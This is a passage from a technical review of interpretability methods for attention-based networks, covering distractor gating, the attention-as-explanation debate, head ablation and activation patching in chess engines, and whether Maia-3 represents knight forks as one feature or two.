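To study why distractors slow learning, Senapati and Hanna analyze a small linear problem. The target is Y = mX + c, where X has mean 0 and variance 1. The model is w₀ + w₁X + w₂D, and the distractor D is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with Y. They calculate the average gradient step, as if the amount of data were unlimited. The model learns w₁ as though D weren't there, but the other two weights interfere with each other:

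w₀ ← w₀ − α(w₀ + w₂/2 − c)

w₂ ← w₂ − α(w₀/2 + w₂/3 − c/2)

Because the distractor D averages ½, the model can use it to account for part of the constant c. The weights still end up at c and 0, but they take a less direct path. With a learning rate α of 0.01, the error in w₀ would halve every 69 steps without the distractor. With it, the slowest part of the error takes about 1,050 steps to halve. Distractors can therefore slow learning even when data is plentiful.

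The slowdown depends on the distractor's offset and scale. If D had mean 0 and variance 1, like X, then w₀ would learn at full speed and w₂ would shrink just as fast. The problem still matters in the control tasks, where the noise variables have offsets. The researchers tested the SAC and TD3 agents with newly drawn offsets, so a network that had used a distractor as part of its constant would make mistakes.

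With gates, the distractor's contribution becomes w₂gD, where g = σ(θ₂) and σ is the sigmoid function, which keeps the gate between 0 and 1. The gate's parameter changes as follows:

θ₂ ← θ₂ − α w₂ g(1 − g)(w₀/2 + w₂g/3 − c/2)

Once w₀ has reached c, this update always closes the gate, unless w₂ is already zero. Earlier in training it can open the gate, as it does when c = 1, w₀ = 0, w₂ = 0.5 and g = 0.5, which make the last bracket about −0.42. Senapati and Hanna therefore write that the update "typically" suppresses a distractor when its contribution is large. In simulations with 50 random starts, the gated model converged faster and more steadily. That is good evidence that gates help, but the equations don't guarantee that each distractor's gate will close. Because Y depends on only one variable, the analysis covers selecting variables but not combining them.

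### The agent nobody has trained on these games

The control tasks aren't games. They have no opponent, no shots to line up and no bricks or asteroids to track. Their distractors are probably also easier to ignore, since Bramlage and Cortese found that random noise harmed their agents less than variables from parallel games did. The gated agent's success therefore can't simply be used to fill the empty cell in the table.

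It does make a good result in that cell more plausible, since it shows that a network can learn demanding tasks when its first stage only selects and ordinary layers do the combining. The direct test would be to keep the diagonal mask on the Atari agent's attention, restore the final fully connected layer, and train the agent on DemonAttack and Asteroids. If it matched the mixing agent, the compounds in the attention maps would be one of several ways to combine variables. If it still failed with its weights kept within bounds to rule out training problems, the case that mixing inside attention matters for these games would be much stronger.

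## Removing heads and altering inputs to test what attention does

Training comparisons show what a type of network can learn, but not what a particular trained agent relies on when it chooses an action. In 2019, researchers who work on language disagreed about whether attention maps, which seem to show this directly, actually do.

### Can attention weights explain a decision?

Jain and Wallace started the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied networks that classify texts, for example film reviews as positive or negative. These networks process a text with a recurrent layer and then take a single attention-weighted sum over the words. The attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights in trained networks, or searched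 for weights as different as possible from the originals, and the prediction often barely changed. They argued that if very different weights give the same prediction, no single set of weights can be the explanation for it.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that much of this freedom follows from arithmetic. Suppose three words would give scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 if each had all the weight. Putting all the weight on the second word gives 0.5, and so does splitting it equally between the first and third. The film reviews average 179 words, so many different weightings give the same score. But in a real network, the attention weights can't be set separately for each review, because one set of parameters produces them all.

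Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to match the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible. This worked, but the new weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this network scored 0.905 on film reviews with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the deliberately different ones. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter.

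They also trained the original type of network with all attention weights set equal. On one news task the score only fell from 0.964 to 0.960, and attention can't explain much in a network that does almost as well without it. Similar caution applies to the Atari agent with address-only attention, which played nearly as well as the full agent.

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes another test, in which Serrano and Smith removed words until the network's decision flipped. The paper reports that combining each attention weight with its gradient predicted a word's importance better than the weight alone. This fits the algebra of attention, since a token's contribution doesn't depend only on its weight.

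Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the outcome of the dispute in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They consider attention maps useful for forming hypotheses, but think only an intervention can establish that a pattern drives behaviour. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with showing this by removing heads, but Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper contains no such experiment. It distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the network does. The Seaquest agent's map of depth and oxygen, for example, is plausible but may not be faithful.

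### Saliency maps in Atari agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers. The claims relied on saliency maps, which colour an image by how much each part matters to the network. Only three claims came with a further experiment, and none of those three were among the nine that relied on attention maps.

For their own tests, Atrey and colleagues used versions of Atari games whose state an experimenter can edit. In Breakout, a gap in the wall of bricks is often bright on the map, and people take this as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. The researchers moved the whole brick pattern sideways, including the tunnel. The highlight faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, so it depended on where the tunnel was. In the maze game Amidar, an enemy's brightness had almost no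 relation to its distance from the player over 1,000 frames, although closer enemies had seemed brighter. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their brightness.

The maps also highlighted the displayed score in Amidar. When the researchers kept resetting the score or replaced it with random numbers, the agent earned less reward, but the maps hardly changed. The agent did depend on the highlighted score, but the maps didn't show how it used it.

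These agents were convolutional networks without attention, and all three kinds of map measured how the output responds to changes in the image, so the results don't transfer directly to attention weights. People can still make the same mistake in reasoning from attention weights, which are even weaker evidence because they leave out the value vectors and every later layer. With named variables, nobody has to guess which object a bright region represents, but "lining up a shot" in Pong is still a guess about what the agent does with the variables, just like "aiming at the tunnel".

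### Hiding variables

If attention weights are a good guide to what an agent uses, the agent should play equally well without the variables that get little weight. To test this, a researcher replaces those variables with uninformative values and compares the scores. If the score stays the same, the agent didn't need the original values in those situations. If it drops, the variables may have mattered, or the replacements may have created inputs unlike anything in training.

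Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, did something similar in five environments with named variables, including Flappy Bird and balancing a pole on a cart. Their replacement was the variable's value in the start state. For a variable with value s and start value b, the policy received

g · s + (1 − g) · b

where g is a mask between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 leaves the variable alone and a mask of 0 hides it. Average returns stayed about the same: 492 with masks and 480 without in Flappy Bird, and 500 both times for the pole.

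However, these masks aren't self-attention weights. The agents were ordinary networks, and Bekkemoen and Langseth trained the masks afterwards, penalising large mask values and changes to the policy's action probabilities. The experiment shows that policies can do without some of their input at a given moment, but it can't show that an agent's own attention would find the right part to keep.

A low mask value also does not necessarily mean that the policy ignores a variable. In Mountain Car, where a car has to get out of a valley, the masks for position and velocity are both 0 in one group of states because the policy acts there much as it does in the start state. It may well use both variables to do so. A mask can also be low because two variables contain the same information. The penalty on large masks then encourages hiding one of them, even if the policy normally uses both.

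Conjunctions produce a recognizable pattern in this test. Suppose an agent flaps only if the bird is low and a pipe is near, and neither is true at the start. When only one is true, hiding both variables changes nothing. When both are true, hiding either one stops the flap. But adding the variables' separate contributions can produce the same pattern if neither contribution alone raises the logit enough to trigger a flap, so the test should compare logits as well as actions.

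### The T-maze agent

Bramlage and Cortese tried a more drastic replacement on an agent in a small maze. To keep finding rewards, the agent has to walk a figure eight through the top left and top right corners in turn, so the best clue to the next reward is where the last one was. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. Its tokens are its last 32 views, one per time step, so attention combines views from different time steps instead of different variables.

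All four heads gave large weights to the first view of the most recent reward. Two also attended to moments when the agent passed through the central corridor. A simple explanation is that the agent works out where it is, and where to go, from the last reward and the time since then. To test this, Bramlage and Cortese replaced every view that had no reward in it with a random view that also had none. The trained agent could no longer solve the task at all.

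They conclude that the memory of the reward guides the agent only together with a more general memory of the maze. The result is evidence that the reward memory is not enough on its own, since the reward views and their timing were kept. It is weaker evidence about which other memories matter. If the replacement included the agent's current view, the agent also could not see the cells around it, which might be enough to explain the failure. Random views also form a sequence that no real walk through the maze could produce. Replacing only the older views, with views from another successful run, would be a fairer test.

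An agent trained with randomized views from the start did learn, given enough time. Bramlage and Cortese suggest that it may have relied on the time between rewards. The normally trained agent couldn't manage with the same information. So altering a trained agent's input can show that it depends on some information even when retraining shows that the task can be learned without it.

Two other observations support part of their account. When the last reward had dropped out of the 32-step window, the agent chose left or right at random, so it needed that memory. An agent with a single head earned only a small fraction of the possible reward, which suggests that one attention pattern wasn't enough. But an agent that needs two memories may simply add their contributions, so using one "in conjunction with" the other doesn't imply that they interact.

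### Changing one variable

Hiding a variable tests whether the agent needs it. To test how the agent responds to the variable, we can change its value instead. For example, we can take a recorded moment in Pong, raise the ball by 10 units, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the logits before and after. If the logit for "up" changes, the policy uses the ball's height in this situation. If it doesn't, the policy may still use the ball's height at other moments, such as when the ball is closer. Repeating the test with the paddle at a different height and subtracting one logit change from the other gives the double difference, so this is the most direct test for a conjunction.

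Altering an input can easily change more than intended. Raising the ball in only the newest of the Atari agents' four time steps also changes its apparent speed. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. Raising the ball in all four steps keeps the speed the same, as long as the new positions are still on the screen.

### Removing a head

To ablate an attention head, a researcher replaces its output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and runs the rest of the network as usual. The two replacements can give very different results. If a head always adds between 1.9 and 2.1 to a logit, with an average of 2, replacing its output with zeros lowers the logit by about 2. Replacing it with the average shifts the logit by at most 0.1, because the head adds nearly the same amount in every game state. Kadem and Zheng also warn that ablation can give later layers inputs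 that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may be unrelated to the head's normal function.

If removing a head changes the agent's output, the output depends on that head, but not necessarily on the combination of variables that its attention map suggests. For example, a Pong head that attends to ball y and player y may affect the output only through ball y. One could test this by setting the head's attention weight on each variable to zero separately, then on both together.

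If nothing changes, the head may be useless, or another component may be doing the same job. According to Kadem and Zheng, researchers have found backup heads that become active only after the removal of another head. In the language model BERT, most heads can go without much loss. The double difference helps here too, with heads in place of variables. Suppose that two heads, A and B, contribute to a logit in one of two ways:

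| | Either head is enough | Both heads are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A and B intact | 1 | 1 |
| Only A intact | 1 | 0 |
| Only B intact | 1 | 0 |
| Neither intact | 0 | 0 |
| Double difference | −1 | 1 |

If two heads back each other up, removing one at a time would make both look unimportant. Finding such backups requires removing heads in pairs or larger groups, and the work grows quickly with the number of heads. The Generals.io agent has 56 heads, most with no clear interpretation, and these form 1,540 pairs.

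### Copying activations

Activation patching takes the replacement values from another run of the same network. The researcher runs the network on an altered position, where a different move is best, and stores its internal values. The researcher then runs it on the original position but overwrites one part, such as a head's output or one square's vector after a certain layer, with the stored values. If the network now favors the original best move less, that part held information about the difference between the positions, and the output depends on it. If the output doesn't change, the part may hold no such information, a backup may supply it, or the alteration may not have changed what the part normally represents.

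In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested Leela Chess Zero this way. The engine normally uses a neural network to help it search through future moves. They used the policy network alone, so any look-ahead had to happen inside it. The network has one token per square and 15 layers with 24 attention heads each.

The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a much smaller one doesn't. In one of them, the first move is White's knight to g6, the second is Black's only reply, capturing the knight with a pawn, and the third is checkmate by White's rook on h4. To alter the positions, they looked for small changes, such as an extra pawn, that ruined the solution but hardly affected the smaller network's preferences. This made the test more likely to detect look-ahead rather than a simple rule of thumb.

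Patching the third move's destination square after layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. (Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) Excluding that square, the first move's square and the altered square, patching the most sensitive remaining square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

### A head that links two moves

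When Jenner and colleagues patched one head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights has the third move's square as the source and the first move's square as the receiving token. In the example, information would flow from h4 to g6.

In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting only this weight to zero cut the correct move's log odds by at least 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

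The head adds information from one square to the token of another, and in these puzzles the policy depends on that addition. The mixture involves more than the pieces now on the two squares. The third move's square may still be empty, but by layer 12 its token can contain information from the whole board, such as what a rook would attack from there. It is less clear whether the two squares also interact, because the ablation removes one term from a sum and doesn't vary the two squares' contents independently.

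Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small separate model that reads information from the network's internal vectors. Given the square of the first move, it predicts the square of the third by multiplying the vectors of pairs of squares, much as an attention head does. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The network's vectors clearly contain information about the third move. But the probe could in principle succeed by finding the most important square on the board, whatever the first move was, so its accuracy doesn't establish that the network represents the two moves as a pair.

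The network also has heads that follow the moves of one kind of piece, like those described earlier. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, they cut the links from the third move's square to every other square except the one the piece would come from, and only in the heads for that kind of piece. Cutting the links in all of those heads prevents them from acting as backups for one another. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while cutting such links in the heads for other pieces had little effect. Heads of this kind apparently combine a square with the squares that a piece could reach from it, before the piece has arrived.

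### Which moves the heads combine

In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the other 17%, the result for L12H12 reverses, and setting the 4,095 other weights to zero does more damage than removing the single link.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, therefore sorted puzzles by which moves share a square, and studied lines of up to seven moves, counting both players' moves. Several heads turned out to link the squares of successive moves:

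| Head | Main links between squares | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| L12H12 | Third, fifth or seventh move to the first; fifth to the third | Reply lands on the same square as the move before it, especially before checkmate |
| L12H17 | Third move to the first | Some five-move lines, especially without checkmate |
| L13H3 | Third move to the first, more weakly | Other five-move lines |
| L11H10 and L11H13 | Little effect from the links tested | Lines in which the first three moves share a square |

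L12H12 responds more to a pattern than to a fixed move number. It links a later move to an earlier one most strongly if the opponent's reply in between lands on the earlier move's square. The link is weaker if all three squares differ, and it disappears if the reply shares its square with the later move. The weight between two squares seems to depend on a third, which would be a conjunction. However, Cruz compared groups of puzzles that also differ in other ways, such as how often they involve a sacrifice. Changing only the reply's square within a single position would be more convincing, though chess rarely allows this.

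The last row of the table shows that patching the whole output of L11H10 or L11H13 has a clear effect in some puzzles, but cutting their links between the squares of the moves has little effect. These heads may carry information between other squares, or spread it over so many links that no single one matters.

Cruz also selected about 600 puzzles where the network favors two different first moves. In lines with the right pattern, L12H12 links the third move to the first within each line but not across lines, so it seems to combine squares that belong to the same plan. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the other line's first move more likely. That could happen without any head comparing the plans, because the probabilities of all moves add up to one, so lowering one raises the others.

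### When later layers override the combination

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network can compute a winning move and then play another. They fed the vectors from intermediate layers into the network's policy output to get a move from each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call "forgotten", an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output didn't.

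The link in L12H12 still worked in these unsolved puzzles. Removing it lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of them, about as often as in the solved puzzles. In 61.6%, removing it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 attention weights together. So the failure doesn't seem to come from a missing combination in this head.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play in the late layers. Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the winning move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step must overturn it. The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause, because when the researchers ran the search that generates the network's training targets, it put 93.1%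 of its weight on the winning move on average.

To test the explanation, researchers shifted the vectors in layer 13 in a direction that makes the policy less concerned with the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, while shifts in random directions helped much less, which is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override. But on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift also led the network to solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, and to fail 129 that it used to get right. The shift probably undoes the override but also encourages attacking moves in general, which suits puzzles.

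An ablation can reveal a combination that affects the logits but doesn't determine which move the network plays. In one forgotten puzzle, a checkmate in two, the network gives the winning move a probability of 5.8%. Removing the single link in L12H12 cuts this to 1.0%, but the network plays a different move with or without the link.

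## A knight fork in a chess network: one feature or two?

A knight forks two pieces when it moves to a square from which it attacks both. In a royal fork, those pieces are the king and the queen. The opponent has to answer the check, and the knight then takes the queen. Each threat is much weaker alone, because a king can often step out of check without losing anything and a queen can usually move away. Attacking the queen is therefore worth far more if the same move gives check. A network could represent this conjunction as one feature, or it could score the two threats separately and add the results.

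David Litman tested this on Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves. All the evidence on its royal forks comes from Litman, who published it in 2026 in three posts on the forum LessWrong and a September paper. In the first two posts, Litman treats one attention head as the place where the network combines the parts of the fork, but he abandons that interpretation in the third.

### A network that plays at a chosen rating

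Maia-3 learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, so a high logit for a fork means that people at the chosen rating would probably play it. The rating k enters the network as a blend of two learned vectors:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

The blend is 86% weak and 14% strong at a rating of 700, and 50% of each at 2500. Monroe and colleagues' network appends one such vector for each player to every square's token, so an experimenter can change the rating without changing any weights.

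The network computes a query from a move's start square and a key from its landing square, and uses their scaled dot product as the move's logit. In a fork, both threats depend on what the knight would attack from the landing square. If each threat adds its own vector to that square's key and the query stays the same, their effects on the logit add. But if the king's position changed the query and the queen's changed the key, the dot product would also include a term that depends on both positions. The output step could therefore treat the fork as two separate features or as one compound feature.

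### When the fork's score settles

The first post uses 500 royal forks from Lichess games. In each one, the knight captures nothing, and the opponent can't capture it immediately. The network is the smallest Maia-3, with 5 million parameters and eight layers of eight heads, set to a rating of 2700.

The experiment uses the logit lens to follow a move's score, or logit, through the network. This technique feeds the vectors from an intermediate point straight into the output step, skipping the remaining layers. Doing this at 18 points gives a curve for each fork. In about 92% of cases, the fork's logit first rises above 2.5 right after the attention step of layer 5, the sixth of the eight layers. The 2.5 threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as the post says.

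Only attention moves information between squares, so it makes sense that an attention step would matter here. In the post's main example, a black knight lands on f2 and attacks the white queen on d3 and the king on h1. In head 5 of layer 5, the row for f2 gives both pieces a large geometric bias, 3.05 for the queen and 3.39 for the king. The query-key match adds 0.62 for the queen and 1.45 for the king. The king therefore gets about three times as much weight as the queen, but both stand out. The f2 square thus attends to both forked pieces, as a fork detector would need. However, the bias follows the knight's move, so it would favour those squares whatever stood on them.

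The lens can also miss information. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) points out that, in networks that normalize their vectors before each step, using the lens is equivalent to setting later steps to zero. A low score after layer 4 shows that the output step couldn't yet use what the network had computed about the fork. The network may already have detected the fork in a form that only later layers could use.

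### Removing one threat at a time

The second post asks what exactly settles at layer 5. Litman first checked whether this is simply where good moves become readable, by following the second-best move in the same positions. Its logit crossed the threshold at many different depths. The next step was to edit the board, keeping the knight move the same but removing one threat or both:

| Move | Share first crossing the threshold after attention in layer 5 |
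|---|---|
| Fork: check and attack on the queen | 92% |
| Check only (queen deleted) | 70% |
| Attack on the queen only (king relocated) | 32% |
| Neither threat | 6% |
| Second-best move in the original position | 18% |

Relocating the king was the harder edit because the new position had to be legal, the king couldn't defend the landing square, and the knight move couldn't uncover a check from another piece. Another 29% or so of the queen-only moves crossed the threshold at layer 6.

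The check-only result was surprising because it suggested that layer 5 had little to do with forks. But the check was still the network's top move in only 172 of 500 positions (34%), while about 70% crossed the threshold at layer 5. Litman concluded that the layer probably handles forcing moves, which demand an immediate reply, and that the attack on the queen has an additional effect.

The percentages nearly add up (92 − 70 − 32 + 6 = −4), but this is weak evidence of addition because a threshold can create an interaction or hide one. If each threat adds 1.5 to a logit that starts at zero, only the fork passes a threshold of 2.5, even though its logit is an exact sum. Checking whether the logits add is a better test.

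In the comments on an earlier post, *watch a chess transformer think*, Litman had already reported that a fork's logit is roughly equal to the sum of the logits for its two threats. That comparison counts the move's basic score twice. Suppose the knight move has a logit of 1 with no threats, and each threat adds 2. The fork then has a logit of 5, while the two single-threat logits add up to 6. The second post corrects this by including the position with neither threat, which gives the double difference used earlier for ball and paddle:

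I = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

This also cancels many side effects of the edits. For example, deleting a queen changes the material balance, but it does so in two of the four positions, and those two have opposite signs in the formula.

Litman expected I to be clearly positive if the network had a dedicated fork feature. The average I across the positions stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 logits at the end. Litman concludes that the fork is "predominantly compositional", meaning the network mostly assembles it from its parts.

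### How strong the case for addition is

The result at layer 5 supports this conclusion well. The fork's logit jumps there by about as much as the two threats would produce separately. The near-zero interactions before layer 5 are much weaker evidence. Eleven of the 18 readings come before layer 5's attention step, when the output step can't yet read most of the forks, so the interaction is almost guaranteed to be small.

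The final reading deserves more weight than the post gives it, because the network chooses its move from the final logits. An extra 1.5 on the fork's logit multiplies its probability relative to any other move by about 4.5. Litman leaves open whether the rise is significant, but suggests that a dedicated fork feature could exist there.

The rise may also have a simpler explanation. According to the first post, layer 7 seems to raise the logits of most strong moves. If it boosts whichever move is already ahead, it will boost forks most, because they are nearly always the best move, while the check alone leads only a third of the time. This would make I positive without any fork feature. One could test this by calculating I only for positions where the knight move leads in all four versions, if there are enough of them.

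The average may also combine different kinds of fork. In the main example, the knight's move is checkmate, so the attack on the queen makes no difference. An accurate score would give the check nearly all the credit, and adding credit for the attack on the queen would overstate the move's value. In ordinary forks, the two threats should reinforce each other. A negative interaction in the checkmating forks could cancel a positive one in the ordinary forks, so it would help to analyze them separately.

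Forks can stand out even if the network simply adds each threat's contribution to the knight move's logit. Suppose that logit starts at 0, each threat adds 3, and the other moves together carry as much weight as a single move with a logit of 4. The knight move then has a probability of 2% with neither threat, 27% with one and 88% with both. The final softmax turns a plain sum into a strong preference for the combination. A network can therefore favor forks much as people do without having a fork feature, so we can't tell from its moves whether it has one or only separate features for the two threats.

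Features inside the network might help show whether the fork is one feature or two. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder, a model that approximates a network's feed-forward steps using features that are mostly inactive, on two layers of an earlier version of Maia-3. One of the 8,192 features marks a square where the player's knight can give check, which is one part of a royal fork. They also report fork features, but their detailed notes on the first 20 features from each layer don't describe one. If a fork feature were inactive on the check-only and queen-only boards, that would be good evidence of a conjunction. Litman had not been able to get the transcoder when the second post appeared.

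### The search for a fork head

The second post also removes the heads of layer 5 one at a time, in 100 fork positions. Without head 5, the fork's logit fell by 2.94 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.27, and the fork was no longer the top move in 62 positions. Removing any other head in the layer changed the logit by at most 0.14 and displaced the fork in at most 11 positions. Head 5 also had by far the largest effect in a later sweep over all the heads in the network, using 300 forks.

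This shows that the fork's score depends on the head, but the test included only knight moves. A head that helped with any good knight move would give the same result, and the shape of this head's geometric bias makes that plausible. Litman raised this problem at the end of the second post, where early tests suggested that the head matters for strong knight moves but not for quiet opening moves or pawn forks.

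The third post follows this up on a larger scale. Its strongest evidence against the original interpretation comes from 250 positions in which a pawn forks the king and queen. The tactic is the same, but removing head 5 raised the fork's logit by only 0.10 on average. A sweep over all heads in 300 pawn forks showed a completely different pattern, with no single dominant head like the one found for knights.

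The other tests use knight moves that aren't forks. "Hollow" attacks target a piece without creating a real threat, for example because the piece is defended. There are 400 of these for each kind of target. Another set divides knight moves into good and bad, and into quiet and attacking. Good moves are the network's first choice. Bad moves rank about tenth or lower and have a probability of at most 2%. Attacking moves create a threat that demands a response, and quiet moves create no new attack. This set excludes captures, promotions, checks and blunders.

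| Knight move | Change in logit when head 5 is removed |
|---|---|
| Royal fork | −2.94 |
| Good and attacking | −0.67 |
| Good and quiet | −0.30 |
| Hollow attack on a pawn | −0.11 |
| Hollow attack on a bishop | −0.01 |
| Hollow attack on a rook | +0.13 |
| Bad and attacking | +0.27 |
| Hollow attack on the queen | +0.56 |
| Bad and quiet | +0.78 |

A positive number means that the head had been suppressing the move. The head suppresses bad quiet moves almost three times as strongly as bad attacking ones, so the post calls it a "knight move auditor" that mainly suppresses pointless moves. Litman later called these knight moves "aimless".

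"Mainly" has to refer to how often the head suppresses moves, because its effect on royal forks is still nearly four times as large. Most legal knight moves are neither forks nor especially useful, so suppression could easily be its most common effect. But the signs of the smaller effects may depend on the method. If the head lowers every knight move by a constant amount, removing its output counts that constant as suppression, whereas replacing the output with its average would not. Using the average would preserve the differences between kinds of moves but might change some signs.

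Using the network's own ranking to choose good and bad moves also biases the evidence toward this result. The ranking already includes head 5's contribution, so the top moves will tend to be ones the head supported and the low-ranked moves ones it suppressed. Even a head that contributed random amounts would show some of this pattern. Classifying the moves with an outside engine would avoid this bias. The bias doesn't affect the comparison of knight and pawn forks, and that comparison is enough to rule out a general fork head.

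The table contains another small test of whether move quality and threats contribute additively to the head's response. Creating a threat increases the head's support for good moves by 0.37 logits and reduces its suppression of bad moves by 0.51. The difference is 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.10 if the groups are independent. The two contributions therefore look roughly additive, with no clear interaction.

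This doesn't change the earlier result on addition, which came from the fork's logit and didn't depend on what head 5 does. The pawn forks make it less likely that the network has a single fork feature that the same attention heads build for every piece. The network could still have a feature specific to knight forks, or separate heads for each piece that supply a shared fork feature in a later feed-forward step.

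### Deeper layers at higher ratings

The September paper varies the rating and measures where in the network forks depend on attention. In the first post, Litman had predicted that tactics would become readable in earlier layers as the rating rose, but the result was the opposite.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, uses the Maia-3 network with 23 million parameters, which has eight layers of 16 heads. The head numbers therefore don't match those in the posts. At each of 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, the experiment removes every head in turn and records how much the logit of the chosen move changes. If m_ℓ is the total size of these changes in layer ℓ, ignoring their signs, the "causal center of mass" is

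Σ ℓ m_ℓ / Σ m_ℓ

The depth of the heads that affect the move can be averaged, weighting each head by the size of its effect. In 368 positions where a knight fork was the top move at every rating, this average increased by 0.880 layers between the lowest and highest rating. For pawn, bishop and rook forks, the increase was between 0.519 and 0.547 layers. The average increased at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces.

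As the rating rose, the best alternative to the fork in the knight positions also moved deeper, by 0.29 layers, and the most likely blunder by 0.318, although both became less probable. This is evidence that the shift doesn't merely reflect growing confidence in a move. A different measurement, the depth at which a fork reaches 75% of its final logit, also increased with the rating.

The paper then edits the board, as in the second post. The shifts in layers, with the pieces for which all four results are available, were:

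| Piece | Fork | Check only | Queen attack only | Fork minus the two parts | Double attack on other pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | 0.533 | 0.284 | 0.183 | +0.066 | 0.256 |
| Knight | 0.864 | 0.400 | 0.342 | +0.122 | 0.558 |
| Rook | 0.516 | 0.343 | 0.286 | −0.113 | 0.273 |

Litman notes that the knight fork's shift exceeds the other two combined, and suggests that the network may represent the fork as more than its two threats added together. By the same reasoning, the network would represent the rook fork as less than the sum of its threats. There is no obvious reason for a network to store the knight fork as a whole but the rook fork as less than a sum.

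One problem is that the comparison has no baseline. Moves that fork nothing also produce a shift, so adding the check-only and queen-only results counts this general shift twice. If we subtract the shift for the best alternative move as a rough baseline, the expected sum is 0.400 + 0.342 − 0.29 = 0.45 for the knight and 0.343 + 0.286 − 0.26 = 0.37 for the rook. Both forks then exceed their expected sums. These figures aren't a proper test either, because the best alternative is a different move on an unedited board, but they show that the rook's result can change sign with the choice of baseline.

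The fourth edited case can't fill this gap because the piece still makes a double attack, on two pieces other than the king and queen. If the network has a general feature for double attacks, this case would activate it. For the knight, this case produces a shift of 0.558, which is larger than the shift from either single threat. The interaction test needs a position with neither threat, which the second post included.

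Even with a perfect baseline, the shifts would be unsuitable for the test, because average depths don't add. Suppose heads in layer 2 handle the check, heads in layer 6 handle the attack on the queen, and the fork's logit is always the exact sum of their contributions. At a low rating, the check heads have an effect of 3 and the queen heads an effect of 1, so the average depth is 3. At a high rating, both have an effect of 3, so the average depth is 4. The fork's average has shifted by one layer, even though the check-only average has stayed at 2 and the queen-only average at 6.

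The shift would look like strong evidence for a single fork feature, even though this network only adds separate effects. The opposite error is also possible, because a true fork feature would produce no shift if it were in a layer that matters equally at all ratings. The measure depends on the location and size of the effects, but not on whether they interact. Logits from the four versions of the board, taken at each rating, would be much more informative.

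The paper's analysis of individual heads bears more directly on whether a knight fork is one feature or two. For knight forks, two heads, L5H2 and L7H12, became four to eight times as influential as the rating rose, and accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. The effect of an earlier head, L2H8, stayed roughly constant. Litman suggests that the early head supplies general information, such as where the valuable pieces are, while the later ones handle the geometry of particular pieces.

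In the attention maps, L5H2 seems to attend most from a valuable piece's square to a square where a knight would fork that piece and another. If so, the weight between the king's square and the landing square should depend on whether there is also a queen to fork. That dependence would be a conjunction inside the attention weights. The description comes from one randomly generated position, but it would be easy to test by deleting the queen and checking whether the king's row still highlights the same square.

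### Reading forks out of Maia-2

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect 172 chess concepts, seven of them forks, from the internal vectors of Maia-2, Maia-3's predecessor. A knight fork in their study means that an unpinned knight already attacks at least two pieces more valuable than itself, whereas in Litman's task the fork is a move that the player could make next.

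Across all the concepts, the probes were right about 96% of the time on balanced test sets, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy hardly changed over 11 rating levels, and it was equally stable for the tactical patterns, which include forks. So Maia-2 appears to keep information about forks even when it imitates weak players.

A linear probe can detect a fork whether the network stores it whole or in parts. Suppose one number in the vector is 1 when a knight attacks the king and 0 otherwise, and another number does the same for the queen. A probe that adds them and classifies a position as a fork when the sum is above 1.5 is always right about royal forks, although neither number represents a fork. In Maia-2, it is also hard to attribute the combination to attention, because convolutional layers process the board first and can combine nearby pieces, and because the tokens that attention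 receives are eight maps of the whole board instead of individual squares.

The study offers another possible explanation for the shift in depth. Jiao and colleagues took positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones, and retrained only its final output layer. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The network evidently already had the information needed for stronger play but had not been using it. If Maia-3 works similarly, its later heads may have more effect at high ratings because the network makes more use of the same threats, without any change in whether it represents them together or separately.

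## Splitting attention heads into smaller, readable units

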